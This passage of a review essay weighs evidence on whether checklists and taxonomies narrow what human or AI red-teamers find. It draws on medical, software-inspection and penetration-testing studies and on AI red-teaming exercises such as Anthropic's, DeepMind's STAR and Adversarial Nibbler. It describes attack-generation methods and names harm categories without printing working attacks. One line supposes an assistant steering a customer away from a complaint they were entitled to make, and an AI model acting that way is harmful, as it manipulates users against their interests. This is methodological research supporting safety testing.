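Other studies of diagnostic checklists have had mixed results. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, includes four of these studies. Three were favourable, and in the fourth, accuracy was no different from usual care. *Diagnostic Errors* reports no significant difference between postgraduate trainees who used a checklist and those who didn't. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists assessing mental disorders were more accurate and more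 confident with a checklist, but they also missed more disorders that were present, which an overall accuracy score can hide.

### How similar these tasks are to red-teaming

Students diagnosing a simulated patient are finished once they reach the one correct diagnosis, but a red-teamer who finds one failure carries on because an AI model has an unknown number of them. The students also chose tests from a fixed menu, while a red-teamer has to think them up. Learning a list of words is even less like red-teaming, because the researcher already knows every right answer and nobody can discover anything new.

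Some of these differences suggest the experiments overstate the danger. A red-teamer sees how the model responds to each attempt, and a strange response may lead to something that isn't on any list. A person dividing 100 starting failures among the branches of a diagram gets no such feedback. Red-teamers also have days or weeks to get past their first ideas.

Other differences suggest the reverse. No contract required the medical students to work through all 17 diagnoses, and no manager tracked how many they had covered. Such pressures could restrict a red team's search far more than any effect on memory. The experiments are therefore better evidence about lists that testers consult for ideas than about lists they have to complete.

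The claim that a checklist frees up memory has less support than the claim that it reminds people of forgotten classes. Kämmer and colleagues suggest that a checklist could spare junior doctors from holding every step and candidate diagnosis in mind. That seems plausible for a junior red-teamer too. But in their experiment, students with a list ordered about as many tests as the control group, and the tests were no more relevant. If the list freed up mental capacity, the students didn't use it to gather better information.

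### Dividing forty hours among twelve classes

A list can also widen a search by stopping testers from returning to their favourite attacks. A simple model shows how this could outweigh a loss of attention to unlisted failures. Suppose that a system has 12 classes of failure, 8 of which are on the list, and that a team has 40 hours. The chance of finding a given class after t hours of work on it is 1 − exp(−r × t), where r is the discovery rate per hour. The expected number of classes found is the sum of these chances:

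Expected classes found = Σ [1 − exp(−r × t)]

All the inputs are invented. With r = 0.3, the first hour on a class gives a 26 per cent chance of finding it, while the eighth adds only about 3 percentage points. A team therefore gains by moving on from a class it has worked on for many hours.

| Plan | Hours | Classes found | Unlisted classes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free testers | 8 on each of 4 familiar listed classes, 1 on each of the other 8 classes | 5.7 | 1.0 |
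| Strict list | 5 on each listed class | 6.2 | 0 |
| Mix | 3.5 on each listed class, 3 on each unlisted class | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Mix with less productive open time (r = 0.075 for unlisted classes) | As in the mix above | 6.0 | 0.8 |

Testers using the strict list find more in total than the free testers but nothing unlisted, so the list narrows the search completely while appearing to improve it. Testers using the mix also have a list, but they find more than twice as many unlisted classes as the free testers because they spend fewer hours on the four favourites.

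This advantage depends on the free testers favouring some classes over others. If they divided their time equally among all 12 classes, they would find 7.6 classes, 2.5 of them unlisted, and the list would add nothing. A manager could check whether testers have favourites by looking at how they spend their hours without instructions.

The result also depends on how productive the open-ended time is. A rate of 0.3 for unlisted classes is generous, because the team can't schedule three hours for a kind of failure nobody has thought of. In practice, it would set aside 12 hours for open-ended testing and lose some of them to dead ends. If the rate for unlisted classes falls to 0.075, the team finds slightly fewer classes with the mix than with the strict list. The two plans are equal at a rate of about 0.1. Below that, the mix may still be the better choice if the unlisted failures are more serious,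 or if automated tools will catch the listed ones.

The psychology experiments are relevant here because reading a list might itself lower the discovery rate for unlisted classes. In this example, the mix gives each unlisted class three times as many hours as the free testers do. Reading the list would have to cut the rate by more than two-thirds, from 0.3 to below 0.1, for the mix to find fewer unlisted classes than the free testers. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, the medical students' accuracy was about a fifth lower than the prompt group's, and that difference may have been chance. Diagnostic accuracy isn't a discovery rate, but if the effect on red-teamers is a similar size, the hours a manager sets aside for open-ended work will matter more than whether the testers have read the list.

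## Experiments and comparisons in software and penetration testing

Software engineers have compared testing methods by having people look for real flaws in documents or working programs. The results are easier to apply to red-teaming than those from experiments on remembering words. But the comparisons mostly counted findings or the categories they fell into, so they largely didn't measure whether a method narrowed what people found.

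### Three ways to inspect a specification

A requirements specification sets out what a program has to do. Development teams often have several people inspect it for faults, such as missing information or contradictory statements. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared inspection methods with 48 graduate students in computer science. Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies and reported it under the same title.

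The participants worked in teams of three. Each person spent up to two hours reading a specification alone and noting faults, and the team then met for up to two hours to draw up a joint report. Every team inspected two documents. One described a system for monitoring water levels in a steam generator and contained 42 known faults. The other described a car's cruise control and contained 26. These faults were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted those documents.

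All participants had a taxonomy of eight fault classes, such as missing functions and inconsistent information. "Unaided" readers got nothing else. Checklist readers also got questions arranged under the taxonomy's headings, such as whether the requirements were consistent with each other. Under the assigned-focus method, which the researchers called "scenarios", each of the three readers got a written procedure for a different group of faults.

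The procedures were much more specific than the checklist questions. In one procedure, the reader worked out when the system should leave each operating mode, then looked for a sequence of events that would trap it in one. A checklist reader had to figure out how to answer each question.

The averages below come from the individual team results that Porter and Votta published. They are shares of the known faults.

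| Participants | Taxonomy only ("unaided") | Taxonomy and checklist | Assigned focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (16 teams) | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professionals (6 teams) | 25% | 16% | 38% |

Porter and Votta combine the first two columns and report that the assigned-focus method raised detection from 35 to 51 per cent among students and from 21 to 38 per cent among professionals. The choice of method made a statistically significant difference in both groups.

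Students who used the checklist did not perform significantly differently from students who read unaided. Professionals who used it did significantly worse than those who read unaided, but this result rests on only four inspections with each method. On the water-level document, the two checklist teams found 7 faults each, and the two unaided teams found 8 and 12. On the cruise-control document, the checklist teams found 3 and 5, and the unaided teams found 7 each. One team carried out two of the four checklist inspections, so if that team was weak, it could account for much of the gap.

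Porter and his co-authors had expected checklists to work poorly. They thought readers with the same general task would cover some parts of a document several times and miss others, and that broad questions wouldn't show them how to find the faults. The results fit this explanation, but the assigned-focus method changed two things at once by dividing the work and providing procedures. A manager who gives each red-teamer a class of attack but no procedure for finding it might get less benefit.

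### What the readers found outside their assigned class

Individual readers given a narrow task found more of the faults that their procedure targeted and were no worse at finding the others. After the experiment, the researchers applied the three procedures themselves and estimated that the procedures covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. Even so, teams using the procedures found more faults in total.

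That is encouraging for managers who want to divide a list among testers, but a study of this size could easily have missed a modest loss. The "other" faults also belonged mostly to familiar classes, and every reader had the full taxonomy. A red-teamer assigned to data theft might therefore still notice a prompt injection, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would notice a kind of failure that nobody had classified.

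The same problem affects the comparison with unaided readers. No team worked without a taxonomy. The experiment compared a short general list with a longer list and with a set of procedures, so it can't show whether having any list reduces unlisted findings.

The researchers recorded which faults the taxonomy covered but the checklist didn't. Porter and Votta's detection rates combine these faults with all the others. Comparing how often unaided readers and checklist readers found these faults alone would come much closer to measuring whether the checklist narrowed what readers found.

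The team meetings produced no net benefit. The professionals' meetings added an average of 5.0 per cent of the known faults but lost 6.7 per cent that somebody had already found. The students' meetings added 3.9 per cent and lost 7.2 per cent. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked people out of their findings, or that people may have forgotten them or been unable to reconstruct them. A red team could lose an odd result in the same way, so it should keep each tester's original notes as well as the agreed report.

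Teams that began with the assigned-focus method had to use it again for the second document, because the researchers worried that anyone who had learned the procedures would carry them over, unnoticed, into supposedly unaided reading. This meant the researchers couldn't rule out that the teams that only ever used assigned focus were simply better.

Both runs also used the same materials, which were shorter than industrial specifications and mostly written in a formal notation that few companies use. The participants read these materials and did not test a running system, whose responses might have led them to something unexpected.

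### A null result in code review

In one experiment on code review, asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Giving them a security checklist as well did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers tailored the checklist to the code change and the vulnerabilities in it.

This looks quite different from the result for the medical students in Berlin, who did much better when their list included the right diagnosis. One possible reason is that a student with a list of diagnoses only has to choose among them, while a code reviewer who reads "check that the program validates its input" still has to find the line where it doesn't. Lists of AI attacks are more like the reviewer's checklist, since a tester who knows that prompt injection exists still has to work out which wording will succeed on a particular system.

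Because the instruction alone made such a difference, anyone evaluating a red-team checklist needs a comparison group that gets the same instruction to look for security failures but no list, like the prompt-only group in Berlin. As in the specification experiments, a checklist's failure to improve detection of known flaws is not evidence that it reduces discovery of unlisted ones.

### Scripted and open-ended tests of a medical-records system

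In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of finding vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, an open-source medical-records system with almost four million lines of code. Two were automated scanning methods, and the other two were scripted and open-ended penetration testing, both done by people who couldn't see the source code.

The scripts came from OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a catalogue of security requirements for web applications. Students and researchers turned its basic level into 131 test cases for OpenMRS. In one, the tester logs in as an administrator and tries to create an account with a very common password, which the system should reject. Two people carried out each test case independently, and a third repeated it if their results differed. The testers recorded failures in 60 cases, and the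 researchers traced these failures to 37 distinct vulnerabilities.

For the open-ended test, 62 graduate students each explored the system for three hours. They recorded their sessions on video and wrote down steps for reproducing anything they found. The students submitted 484 reports. The researchers then discarded reports that they couldn't understand or reproduce, merged duplicates, and split reports that described several flaws. This left 185 vulnerabilities. (Some passages of the preprint give 229 for the open-ended test and 38 for the scripted one, but its tables agree on 185 and 37.)

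| Outcome | Scripted | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 37 | 185 |
| More severe vulnerabilities | 32 | 165 |
| Vulnerabilities that no other method found | 11 | 157 |
| OWASP categories with a finding, of 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Findings outside the OWASP categories | 1 | 1 |
| Average findings per hour, as reported by student teams | 0.69 | 2.22 |

The categories come from OWASP's Top Ten for web applications, which is separate from its list for language models. The tests did not cover one category, outdated components, so the maximum was nine.

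The open-ended method produced many more findings, apparently with slightly less coverage. About nine in ten findings from each method were in the more severe group, so the extra ones weren't mostly trivial. But 62 explorers missed 11 vulnerabilities that the scripted testers found. The scanners missed them too, so a team that dropped its scripts because exploration was so productive would have left them unfixed.

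The two tests differed in time spent and familiarity with the software, as well as in method. The open-ended test took 186 person-hours. At the students' reported rate, 37 scripted findings would have taken only about 54 hours, though this estimate is rough because researchers did part of the scripted work. The open-ended test also came at the end of a semester, when the students knew OpenMRS well and had already written scripts for it.

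Before the students explored freely, they had spent months learning from lists of what OWASP and MITRE considered important. In *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course*, Elder, Shu and colleagues (2021) describe building the course's assignments around the same OWASP standard that supplied the scripts. The course also covered the OWASP Top Ten, the 25 most dangerous weaknesses and MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. One assignment required every team to write ten test cases about logging, which is how a system records what its users do.

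Porter's team had designed its experiment to avoid this kind of carry-over. Elder's students did their "open-ended" testing without a script, but after extensive training with lists. Elder and colleagues suggest that mapping flaws to the standard may have given the students a deeper understanding of a wider range of problems. If so, the standard helped produce the 185 findings. But no comparison group explored OpenMRS without this training, so the training could have helped or hindered the students.

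Most of the students began the course with little security experience, but they were hardly novices by the end. Research cited in the course paper suggests that this matters. Itkonen and colleagues found that exploratory testers draw on knowledge of the subject area, the system and software engineering in general. Being able to apply this knowledge on the spot may be one reason exploration can be more efficient than scripted testing. In interviews, Votipka and colleagues found that hackers and software testers follow similar processes but get different results because of what they know. A study meant to compare methods can therefore end up measuring differences in training instead.

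### Number of findings

The difference in findings per hour is a fairly solid result for these students. It comes from 12 teams per method, after the researchers removed one outlier from each group, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the figure of 2.22 an hour counts a flaw once for every student who found it. All 62 students produced 185 distinct findings in 186 hours, or about one an hour. That lower figure matters more to a manager deciding whether to hire more explorers, because the tenth explorer will repeat much of what the first nine have done.

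The total also depends on what counts as a separate vulnerability. Elder and her co-authors counted two flaws separately if developers could fix them independently, or if it was unclear whether they could. One hundred of the open-ended findings were cross-site scripting, where a program accepts code typed into a form and later runs it in somebody's browser. Students found these flaws quickly because, once they had learned the technique, they could try it on one field after another. Without these findings, the open-ended total falls to 85, which is still more than twice the scripted total. The ratio of five to one therefore exaggerates how much more students discovered through open-ended testing.

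Scripted testing also produces nothing new once testers have carried out all 131 cases, until somebody writes more. Some of the students expected both methods to slow down, because new test cases would become harder to invent and explorers would run out of ideas. Three hours per person is probably too short to show when open-ended testing slows down.

An earlier comparison, which Elder and colleagues set out to follow up, produced the opposite result. In work published in 2011 and 2013, Austin and colleagues tested three other medical-records systems and found 136 vulnerabilities with scripted testing but only 13 with open-ended testing. Elder and colleagues give the findings per hour for each system, so readers can estimate how long the scripted tests took.

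| System | Scripted findings | Of these, about logging | Scripted hours (estimated) | Open-ended findings | Open-ended hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMR | 63 | 37 | 115 | 12 | 30 |
| Tolven eCHR | 36 | 29 | 38 | 0 | 15 |
| PatientOS | 37 | 33 | 67 | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 136 | 99 | 220 | 13 | 59 |

This time, the scripted testers had nearly four times as many hours as the explorers. A team of six explored OpenEMR, but only one person explored each of the other two systems. When one person finds nothing in 15 hours, the cause might be a weak method, a weak tester or bad luck, and there were too few explorers to tell which.

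Unequal time doesn't explain the whole reversal, because the scripted testers also found more per hour. Much of their lead came from logging and auditing, which accounted for 58 of the 137 test cases used on each system and 99 of the 136 scripted findings. If a system keeps hardly any records, many of those cases could fail for the same reason. Austin and colleagues didn't publish their rules for deciding when two failures counted as one vulnerability, so it isn't clear how many of the findings are repeats.

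Removing the logging findings leaves 37 findings from scripted testing and 13 from exploration. The time spent on logging cases should also be removed. If every test case took equally long, the remaining 79 would account for about 127 of the 220 hours. The scripted rate would then be about 0.29 findings an hour, against 0.22 for exploration. On OpenEMR, the only system with more than one explorer, both rates would be about 0.4 an hour.

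These adjusted rates are rough, but they make the early result much weaker evidence that scripts are better at finding vulnerabilities in general. That result came partly from the script's many logging tests, which found many logging problems. Elder's script had only 5 logging cases out of 131, and it led to 3 logging findings. Her students, who had all practised writing logging tests, found 9 logging problems while exploring, but none of Austin's explorers found any.

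The two comparisons favour open-ended testing for trained testers who know the system, but they don't establish a general advantage for either method. In both, the method given more hours also produced more findings, and the contents of the scripts changed the totals considerably.

### Category coverage

Lists should have a clearer advantage in breadth of coverage, because a script can send testers to categories they would otherwise neglect. Elder's scripted testers had findings in all nine categories within the study's scope. The explorers had five times as many findings, but in only seven categories. In Austin's work, scripted findings fell into six of the 2021 categories and open-ended findings into four.

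However, the scripted testers' advantage in Elder's study depends on a single vulnerability. The researchers classified it under both of the categories that the explorers missed: software and data integrity failures, and server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. If the scripted testers had missed it, the two methods would have tied at seven categories each.

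A category also counts as covered whether it contains one finding or a hundred. Injection flaws, which include cross-site scripting, made up 119 of the 185 open-ended findings. The largest category in scripted testing was identification and authentication failures, with 13 of the 37 findings. Open-ended testing found 10 such flaws in far more hours. The script drew on the OWASP standard, which has detailed requirements for passwords and logins, so it seems to have made testers thorough in the areas the standard covers in detail.

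In Austin's results, the scripted tests reached more categories than the exploration did, but almost three-quarters of the findings concerned logging. A count of categories can therefore be misleading, because a team could follow a script across many categories and still spend most of its effort on one.

People still chose easy work when they had a list. Elder's students wrote more than 390 scripted test cases, but the researchers could use only 86. Some were poor, and many were duplicates because the teams worked separately and generally picked the easier security concepts. The researchers wrote another 45 cases to cover more of the standard, but the script still tested only 63 of the 87 basic requirements that applied to OpenMRS. The shared list improved coverage only after someone checked what the teams had skipped. A manager using the assigned-focus method could do this in advance.

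The results also bear on Gary McGraw's argument that lists draw testers towards coding bugs and away from design flaws. OWASP's category for insecure design contained 7 of the 37 scripted findings (19 per cent) and 26 of the 185 open-ended ones (14 per cent), the opposite of what he predicted. But if the many injection flaws are left out of both totals, the shares become 22 per cent for scripted testing and 39 per cent for exploration, as he would have expected. Because the result reverses when one common bug is excluded, it isn't good evidence for or against his argument. The category is also only a rough match for what McGraw meant by design flaws.

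### Findings outside the list

In Elder's study, the scripted testers as a group made one finding that didn't fit any OWASP category, and so did the 62 people who explored freely. There are several problems with concluding from this that the list made testers miss almost nothing.

The most serious problem is that the researchers sorted the findings using a different list from the one the scripts were based on. The scripts came from a standard published in 2019, the students tested in 2020, and the researchers sorted the findings into the 2021 edition of the Top Ten. A finding could fit under "injection" without matching any test case or any requirement in the standard. To count strictly unlisted findings, the researchers would have had to check all 185 against the 2019 standard.

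The broad categories also hide a lot of variety. Elder and colleagues counted 28 types of weakness among the students' findings using MITRE's more detailed catalogue, while the Top Ten grouped them under seven headings. Many of the 157 vulnerabilities that only the explorers found were familiar flaws in places the script hadn't tested. These matter as much to someone defending a hospital's records as a new kind of flaw would. They also suggest that ticking off "injection" after a few test cases gives unwarranted confidence, and the same would be true of "prompt injection" on an AI checklist.

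OpenMRS did contain problems that the Top Ten missed. Source-code scanners reported 823 vulnerabilities, 436 of which had no OWASP category. The other methods found only one of the 823. People who test a program from the outside can't see its code, so they might have missed these problems with or without a list. The students' training could also have kept their attention on familiar flaws. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

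Austin's work contains a faint sign that scripts narrow what testers find. Two of the 13 open-ended findings fell outside the 2021 OWASP categories, compared with none of the 136 scripted findings. Both came from OpenEMR, where six people explored for 30 hours in total, while roughly 115 hours of scripted testing on the same system produced no such findings. But two findings by one team are very little evidence, and the OWASP list was published a decade after the tests, so it doesn't establish whether the two findings were unlisted at the time.

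Scripted tests can still lead to unexpected flaws if somebody investigates the results. One of Elder's scanners raised eight alerts for SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database. Six were false alarms, but the other two led the researchers to a different problem, the exposure of sensitive patient information in a web address. The same scanner raised 2,537 alerts for another kind of attack. None identified a flaw of that kind, but 53 pointed to real flaws of other types. The researchers noticed because they read the alerts and corrected the labels, whereas a team that only totalled the alerts by category would have misclassified these flaws.

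A better experiment would need a more detailed list or a very large number of testers. Suppose a list halves the number of unlisted findings. For an experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, the group without a list would need to make about 47 unlisted findings, if findings arrive independently and both groups have equal hours. Elder's explorers made one finding outside the Top Ten in 186 hours. At that rate, 47 findings would take around 8,700 hours, or about 2,900 students exploring for three hours each. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single finding. But sorting findings against individual test cases or specific types of weakness would probably classify many more as unlisted, which would make a trial of a realistic size possible.

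## Studies of people testing AI models with and without a taxonomy

Researchers may not yet have published an experiment that randomly assigns human red-teamers to a taxonomy or to open instructions and measures whether the taxonomy narrows what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. They report that little earlier work examines how specific instructions affect crowdworkers (people hired online for short tasks) who attack AI systems. Their own experiment varied the instructions but used AI attackers.

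The closest experiment with human testers dates from 2020 and used a much simpler kind of model than today's chatbots. In each of the larger exercises that followed, all testers got the same style of instructions, so comparing two exercises also means comparing different people, models and years.

Organisers have mostly chosen to use categories without this evidence. In 21 of the 26 human red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues sorted by target, organisers directed testers to specific categories of harm. In the other 5, they left the target open.

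### Eighteen people and a list of language skills

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a testing method called CheckList. It lists ten capabilities that a language model might need, such as coping with negation, typos or the order of events, and three types of test for each. Software then turns one sentence pattern into hundreds of test cases.

Eighteen people with training in language processing spent two hours, including instructions, testing a model that judged whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Only one had worked on that task before. The researchers asked everyone to write tests that explored different capabilities. Six got no further help, six got short descriptions of capabilities to test, and six got both the descriptions and software for writing tests.

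| Average per person | No list | List only | List and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The paper's main result is that users of the method found almost three times as many bugs, based on comparing the first column with the last. Most of that gain came with the list alone. People who had only the list found 2.5 times as many bugs as people without it. Those who also had the software found another 0.7 of a bug on average, which could easily be chance in groups of six.

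People with the list wrote more tests, and about 54 per cent of their tests revealed a bug, compared with 38 per cent for people without it. Bug counts varied around the average by 1.2 in the group without a list and by 1.7 in the group with only the list. If those figures are standard deviations, the gap between the two groups' averages is nearly four times its standard error, which is a strong result for such a small experiment.

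In this study, a test counted as a "bug" if the participant rated its failures at least 3 out of 5 for severity, so two tests that exposed the same weakness counted as two bugs. But participants don't seem to have exaggerated the severity, because a newcomer who rated the bugs separately gave nearly identical totals.

Lists helped much more here than in specification reading and code review, where they added little or nothing. This is probably because the model was bad at most of what was on the list. It failed 98 per cent of the researchers' test pairs whose questions differed only in the word "before" or "after", so anyone who thought of testing the order of events would find a bug almost immediately. Red-teaming a current chatbot is probably more like code review, since developers train their models to resist well-known attacks.

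Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how many bugs fell outside the list. But they sorted the tests by capability afterwards, and the group without a list had tested only vocabulary, synonyms and other word relations, robustness to typos and similar changes, and occasionally who did what to whom. All of these were on the list, so this group seems to have found nothing the list didn't cover.

That is only weak evidence against narrowing, because the group found about 13 bugs in total, the headings are broad, and two hours is a short time. But it suggests that inexperienced testers without a list start with the obvious, as the free testers did in the earlier model of forty hours and twelve classes.

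In a separate session of about five hours, the team responsible for Microsoft's commercial sentiment analysis model tried the method on that model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. The team thought of about 30 tests, had time to build about 20, and found many unknown bugs, even though it had already tested the model extensively. It also proposed capabilities that weren't on the list, such as recognising a complaint that depends on an unstated expectation, as when a customer writes that there was no air conditioning.

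So a list can prompt people to go beyond it. Ribeiro and colleagues presented their list as a starting point and encouraged users to add capabilities of their own. Asking people to add items may work better than warning them that some are missing, which helped little in the fault-tree experiments. But Microsoft had no second team working without the list, so its staff might have had the same ideas anyway.

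### Nearly 39,000 attacks with open instructions

Chatbots made this sort of testing harder to organise. Whether two questions mean the same thing has a yes-or-no answer, but people disagree about which chatbot replies are harmful, and a conversation can cover almost any subject.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked 324 American crowdworkers to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers saw a brief list of example topics but no definition of harm, and they chose their own subjects. They wrote down a plan before each conversation and rated their success afterwards. After collecting 38,961 attacks, the researchers plotted them by similarity and named the clusters they saw.

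The attacks produced failures ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. Ganguli and colleagues thought their collection was more diverse than an earlier one of about 5,000 conversations, at least partly because it was larger, but they hadn't measured the difference.

There were also fewer independent searches than the number of testers suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, or more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The company paid most of them for each set of five conversations, so a worker who found a reliable approach had some reason to reuse it. Open instructions can't make a search broad if a few people with settled habits write most of the attacks.

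Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's exercise neither uncovered nor considered copyright and trademark issues, which were among the categories used by the experts who tested DALL-E 2, an image generator. Copyright is a more obvious worry with images, but crowdworkers could still have asked for pages of a copyrighted novel. Perhaps it didn't occur to them, or perhaps the wording of the task put them off, since copying a novel is hardly obnoxious. Even without a taxonomy, instructions can suggest what sort of failure the organisers want.

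### Instructions assembled from random parts

Google DeepMind tried almost the opposite approach in January 2024. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had 225 red-teamers hold 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with up to five parameters:

- a rule from the company's safety policy for the tester to make the model break
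- how hostile the tester should be
- a use to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the tester chose freely
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target

This is related to the assigned-focus method, but the program gave testers a new combination each time and no procedure for finding faults.

One of the researchers' two measures of coverage was how evenly the attacks were spread across races, genders and combinations of the two. The spread was fairly even, except for a few groups from which they couldn't recruit enough people. But the program had chosen the groups at random, so an even spread mostly confirms that testers followed their instructions.

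For the other measure, the researchers compared the conversations to attacks from Anthropic's exercise and from one at the DEF CON hacker conference, which both gave more open instructions. They also included conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a Google model's behaviour as undesirable. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and placed them on a map with similar ones close together. A program then divided the map into 20 clusters, and reviewers named them.

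The table groups some of those clusters and gives each group's share of the conversations from each source.

| Subject | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Model unable to respond | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Race and gender bias, demographic hate | 6% | 15% | 7% | 51% |
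| Crime, malicious requests, drugs and explosives | 4% | 45% | 9% | 7% |
| Passwords and personal data | 3% | 3% | 25% | 0.4% |

The three exercises concentrated on different subjects. STAR's testers spent half their conversations on prejudice because their instructions asked them to. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had less detailed instructions, drifted towards the topic of crime, and many DEF CON participants tried to extract private data. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions don't produce broader coverage than highly structured ones.

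The figures partly support them. The four largest clusters held 66 per cent of STAR's conversations, 62 per cent of Anthropic's and 52 per cent of DEF CON's. By this crude measure, Anthropic's open exercise was about as concentrated as STAR, and DEF CON's was somewhat broader. But the three exercises used different models and testers, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would have varied the methods experimentally.

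The first three rows of the table are more worrying, because they contain almost half of the conversations that users flagged but only about 1 per cent of those from each exercise. The cluster for image analysis and software, for example, made up 13 per cent of the flagged conversations, but it contained only one of the 3,767 conversations sampled from Anthropic's exercise and none of STAR's. Anthropic's testers were free to attack the model's handling of code but hardly ever did, while STAR's instructions directed testers to social harms.

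Some of this gap is harmless. A useless restaurant recommendation may annoy a user, but safety teams aren't looking for that sort of failure. STAR's testers also couldn't upload documents, and Anthropic's crowdworkers attacked models from 2022 or earlier, which fewer people would have relied on for programming. Still, a company that used any of these three exercises to decide what to fix would have learned very little about half of what its users flagged.

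STAR's structure helped the researchers find a pattern that a looser exercise could easily have missed. The program combined race and gender at random, so they could check whether the combination had an effect beyond that of each one separately. They found that it did, and that the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testers who worked through a list of races and then a list of genders might have seen nothing alarming in either. Combining existing categories can therefore reveal new patterns, though this failure is still a stereotype and would fit an existing heading.

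Testers also recorded whether the chatbot had broken any rule other than the one assigned to them. This takes little extra effort and catches some problems that would go unrecorded if testers reported only on their assigned rule. The other rules were still limited to those in the company's policy.

Weidinger and colleagues warn that such detailed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest giving them the parameters as inspiration instead. A random assignment adds variety for a crowdworker who would otherwise try the same trick again, but it may take an expert away from a promising idea.

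### An open contest with a box for "Other"

In 2023, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues ran a public contest to find harmless-looking requests that caused image generators to produce unsafe pictures (*Adversarial Nibbler*, 2024). For example, a request that mentions only paint or fruit juice may produce an image that looks like blood. Anyone could enter, but the contest named four categories of harm: sexual images, violence, stereotypes and hate symbols. Feffer and colleagues count it among the exercises with specific targets.

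The organisers kept these categories broad so that participants could use their own judgement. Participants labelled each image they submitted with the kind of attack, the harm and the group affected. For each label, they could choose "Other" and write their own description. These answers are more useful than what most exercises collect, because counting the "Other" answers for harm would roughly give the number of unlisted findings, provided someone checked that they fitted none of the four headings.

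The website also saved every attempt, including those that participants didn't submit, so researchers can distinguish areas where people looked and found nothing from areas where nobody looked. The two are easy to confuse when a report contains only successful attacks.

Of the 214 people who tried the contest, 88 submitted something. Visitor statistics suggest that well over half were in North America and hardly any in Africa or Oceania. An open invitation and a free-text box don't help when no participant has the relevant knowledge, such as which symbols are hateful in a country where none of them live. A taxonomy written with help from people in that country might do better.

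### Marking a taxonomy with its own answers

Research on taxonomies often reports category coverage, the share of a taxonomy's classes that a set of tests reaches. The result can be circular, because someone who writes at least one test for every class gets 100 per cent before any model has answered a question. The calculation also excludes classes that the taxonomy lacks.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, provide a clear example of testing with a taxonomy, although a language model wrote their tests. They started with eight broad kinds of risk, including crime, privacy and misinformation, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to expand them, by analogy with an existing taxonomy of bias, into 71 main headings and 2,255 specific descriptors. A program then generated about 128,000 questions, choosing descriptors to spread the questions evenly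 across the taxonomy.

The even spread comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose the questions, so it doesn't support their description of the coverage as comprehensive. The spread would have been just as even if the taxonomy had left out half of the important risks. None of the eight categories is about prompt injection, for instance, which OWASP ranks first, and adding more questions from the same taxonomy wouldn't fill that gap.

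The more finely a taxonomy is divided, the worse other people's tests will look when measured against it. A tester who wrote one question for each of the 71 main headings would cover all the headings, but if each question used one descriptor, the questions would also cover only about 3 per cent of the descriptors.

Two taxonomies can give opposite results about which set of tests covers more. If each has 12 classes and they share 6, tests written from either one cover all of its own classes and half of the other's. A paper on either taxonomy could therefore accurately report that its own tests cover every class and the other's cover half.

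Spreading questions evenly across the list is still useful for comparing results between its categories. When Zhang and colleagues put a sample of the questions to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, it scored about 96 out of 100 for safety on crime but only 76 on environmental and social ethics. An open exercise that concentrated on crime, as Anthropic's did, might have made the model look safer than it was.

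The CheckList experiment has a mild form of the same problem. People who had the list tested more than twice as many capabilities, but these were the capabilities on the list. The bug counts are better evidence because they weren't limited to bugs that fit the list.

Weidinger and colleagues avoided part of the problem by drawing their clusters from the conversations themselves. But they had to choose the number of clusters in advance, and about a quarter of the conversations came from STAR. This may be why three of the 20 clusters concern race or gender prejudice, while one covers both image analysis and software. A subject that is tested heavily can be split into more clusters, which makes the coverage look more varied.

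The conversations flagged by users are a fairer measure because no red team chose them, but users can flag only what they notice. For example, a customer may never find out that an assistant steered them away from a complaint they were entitled to make. Retesting a system with new attacks is another outside check, provided the people who devise those attacks aren't working from the same list.

### AI attackers with different instructions

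Feffer and colleagues used the same AI model as the attacker throughout, to avoid differences between testers. They had a model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises with human testers, including Anthropic's, so that each version named one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version used only the phrase "physical harm", the middle version named loss of life, and the specific version added a means of causing it. The attacker generated 100 prompts from each of the 45 versions and used them against five target models. Another AI model judged whether each response was harmful enough to count as a success.

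| Kind of harm | Broad instruction | Middle | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
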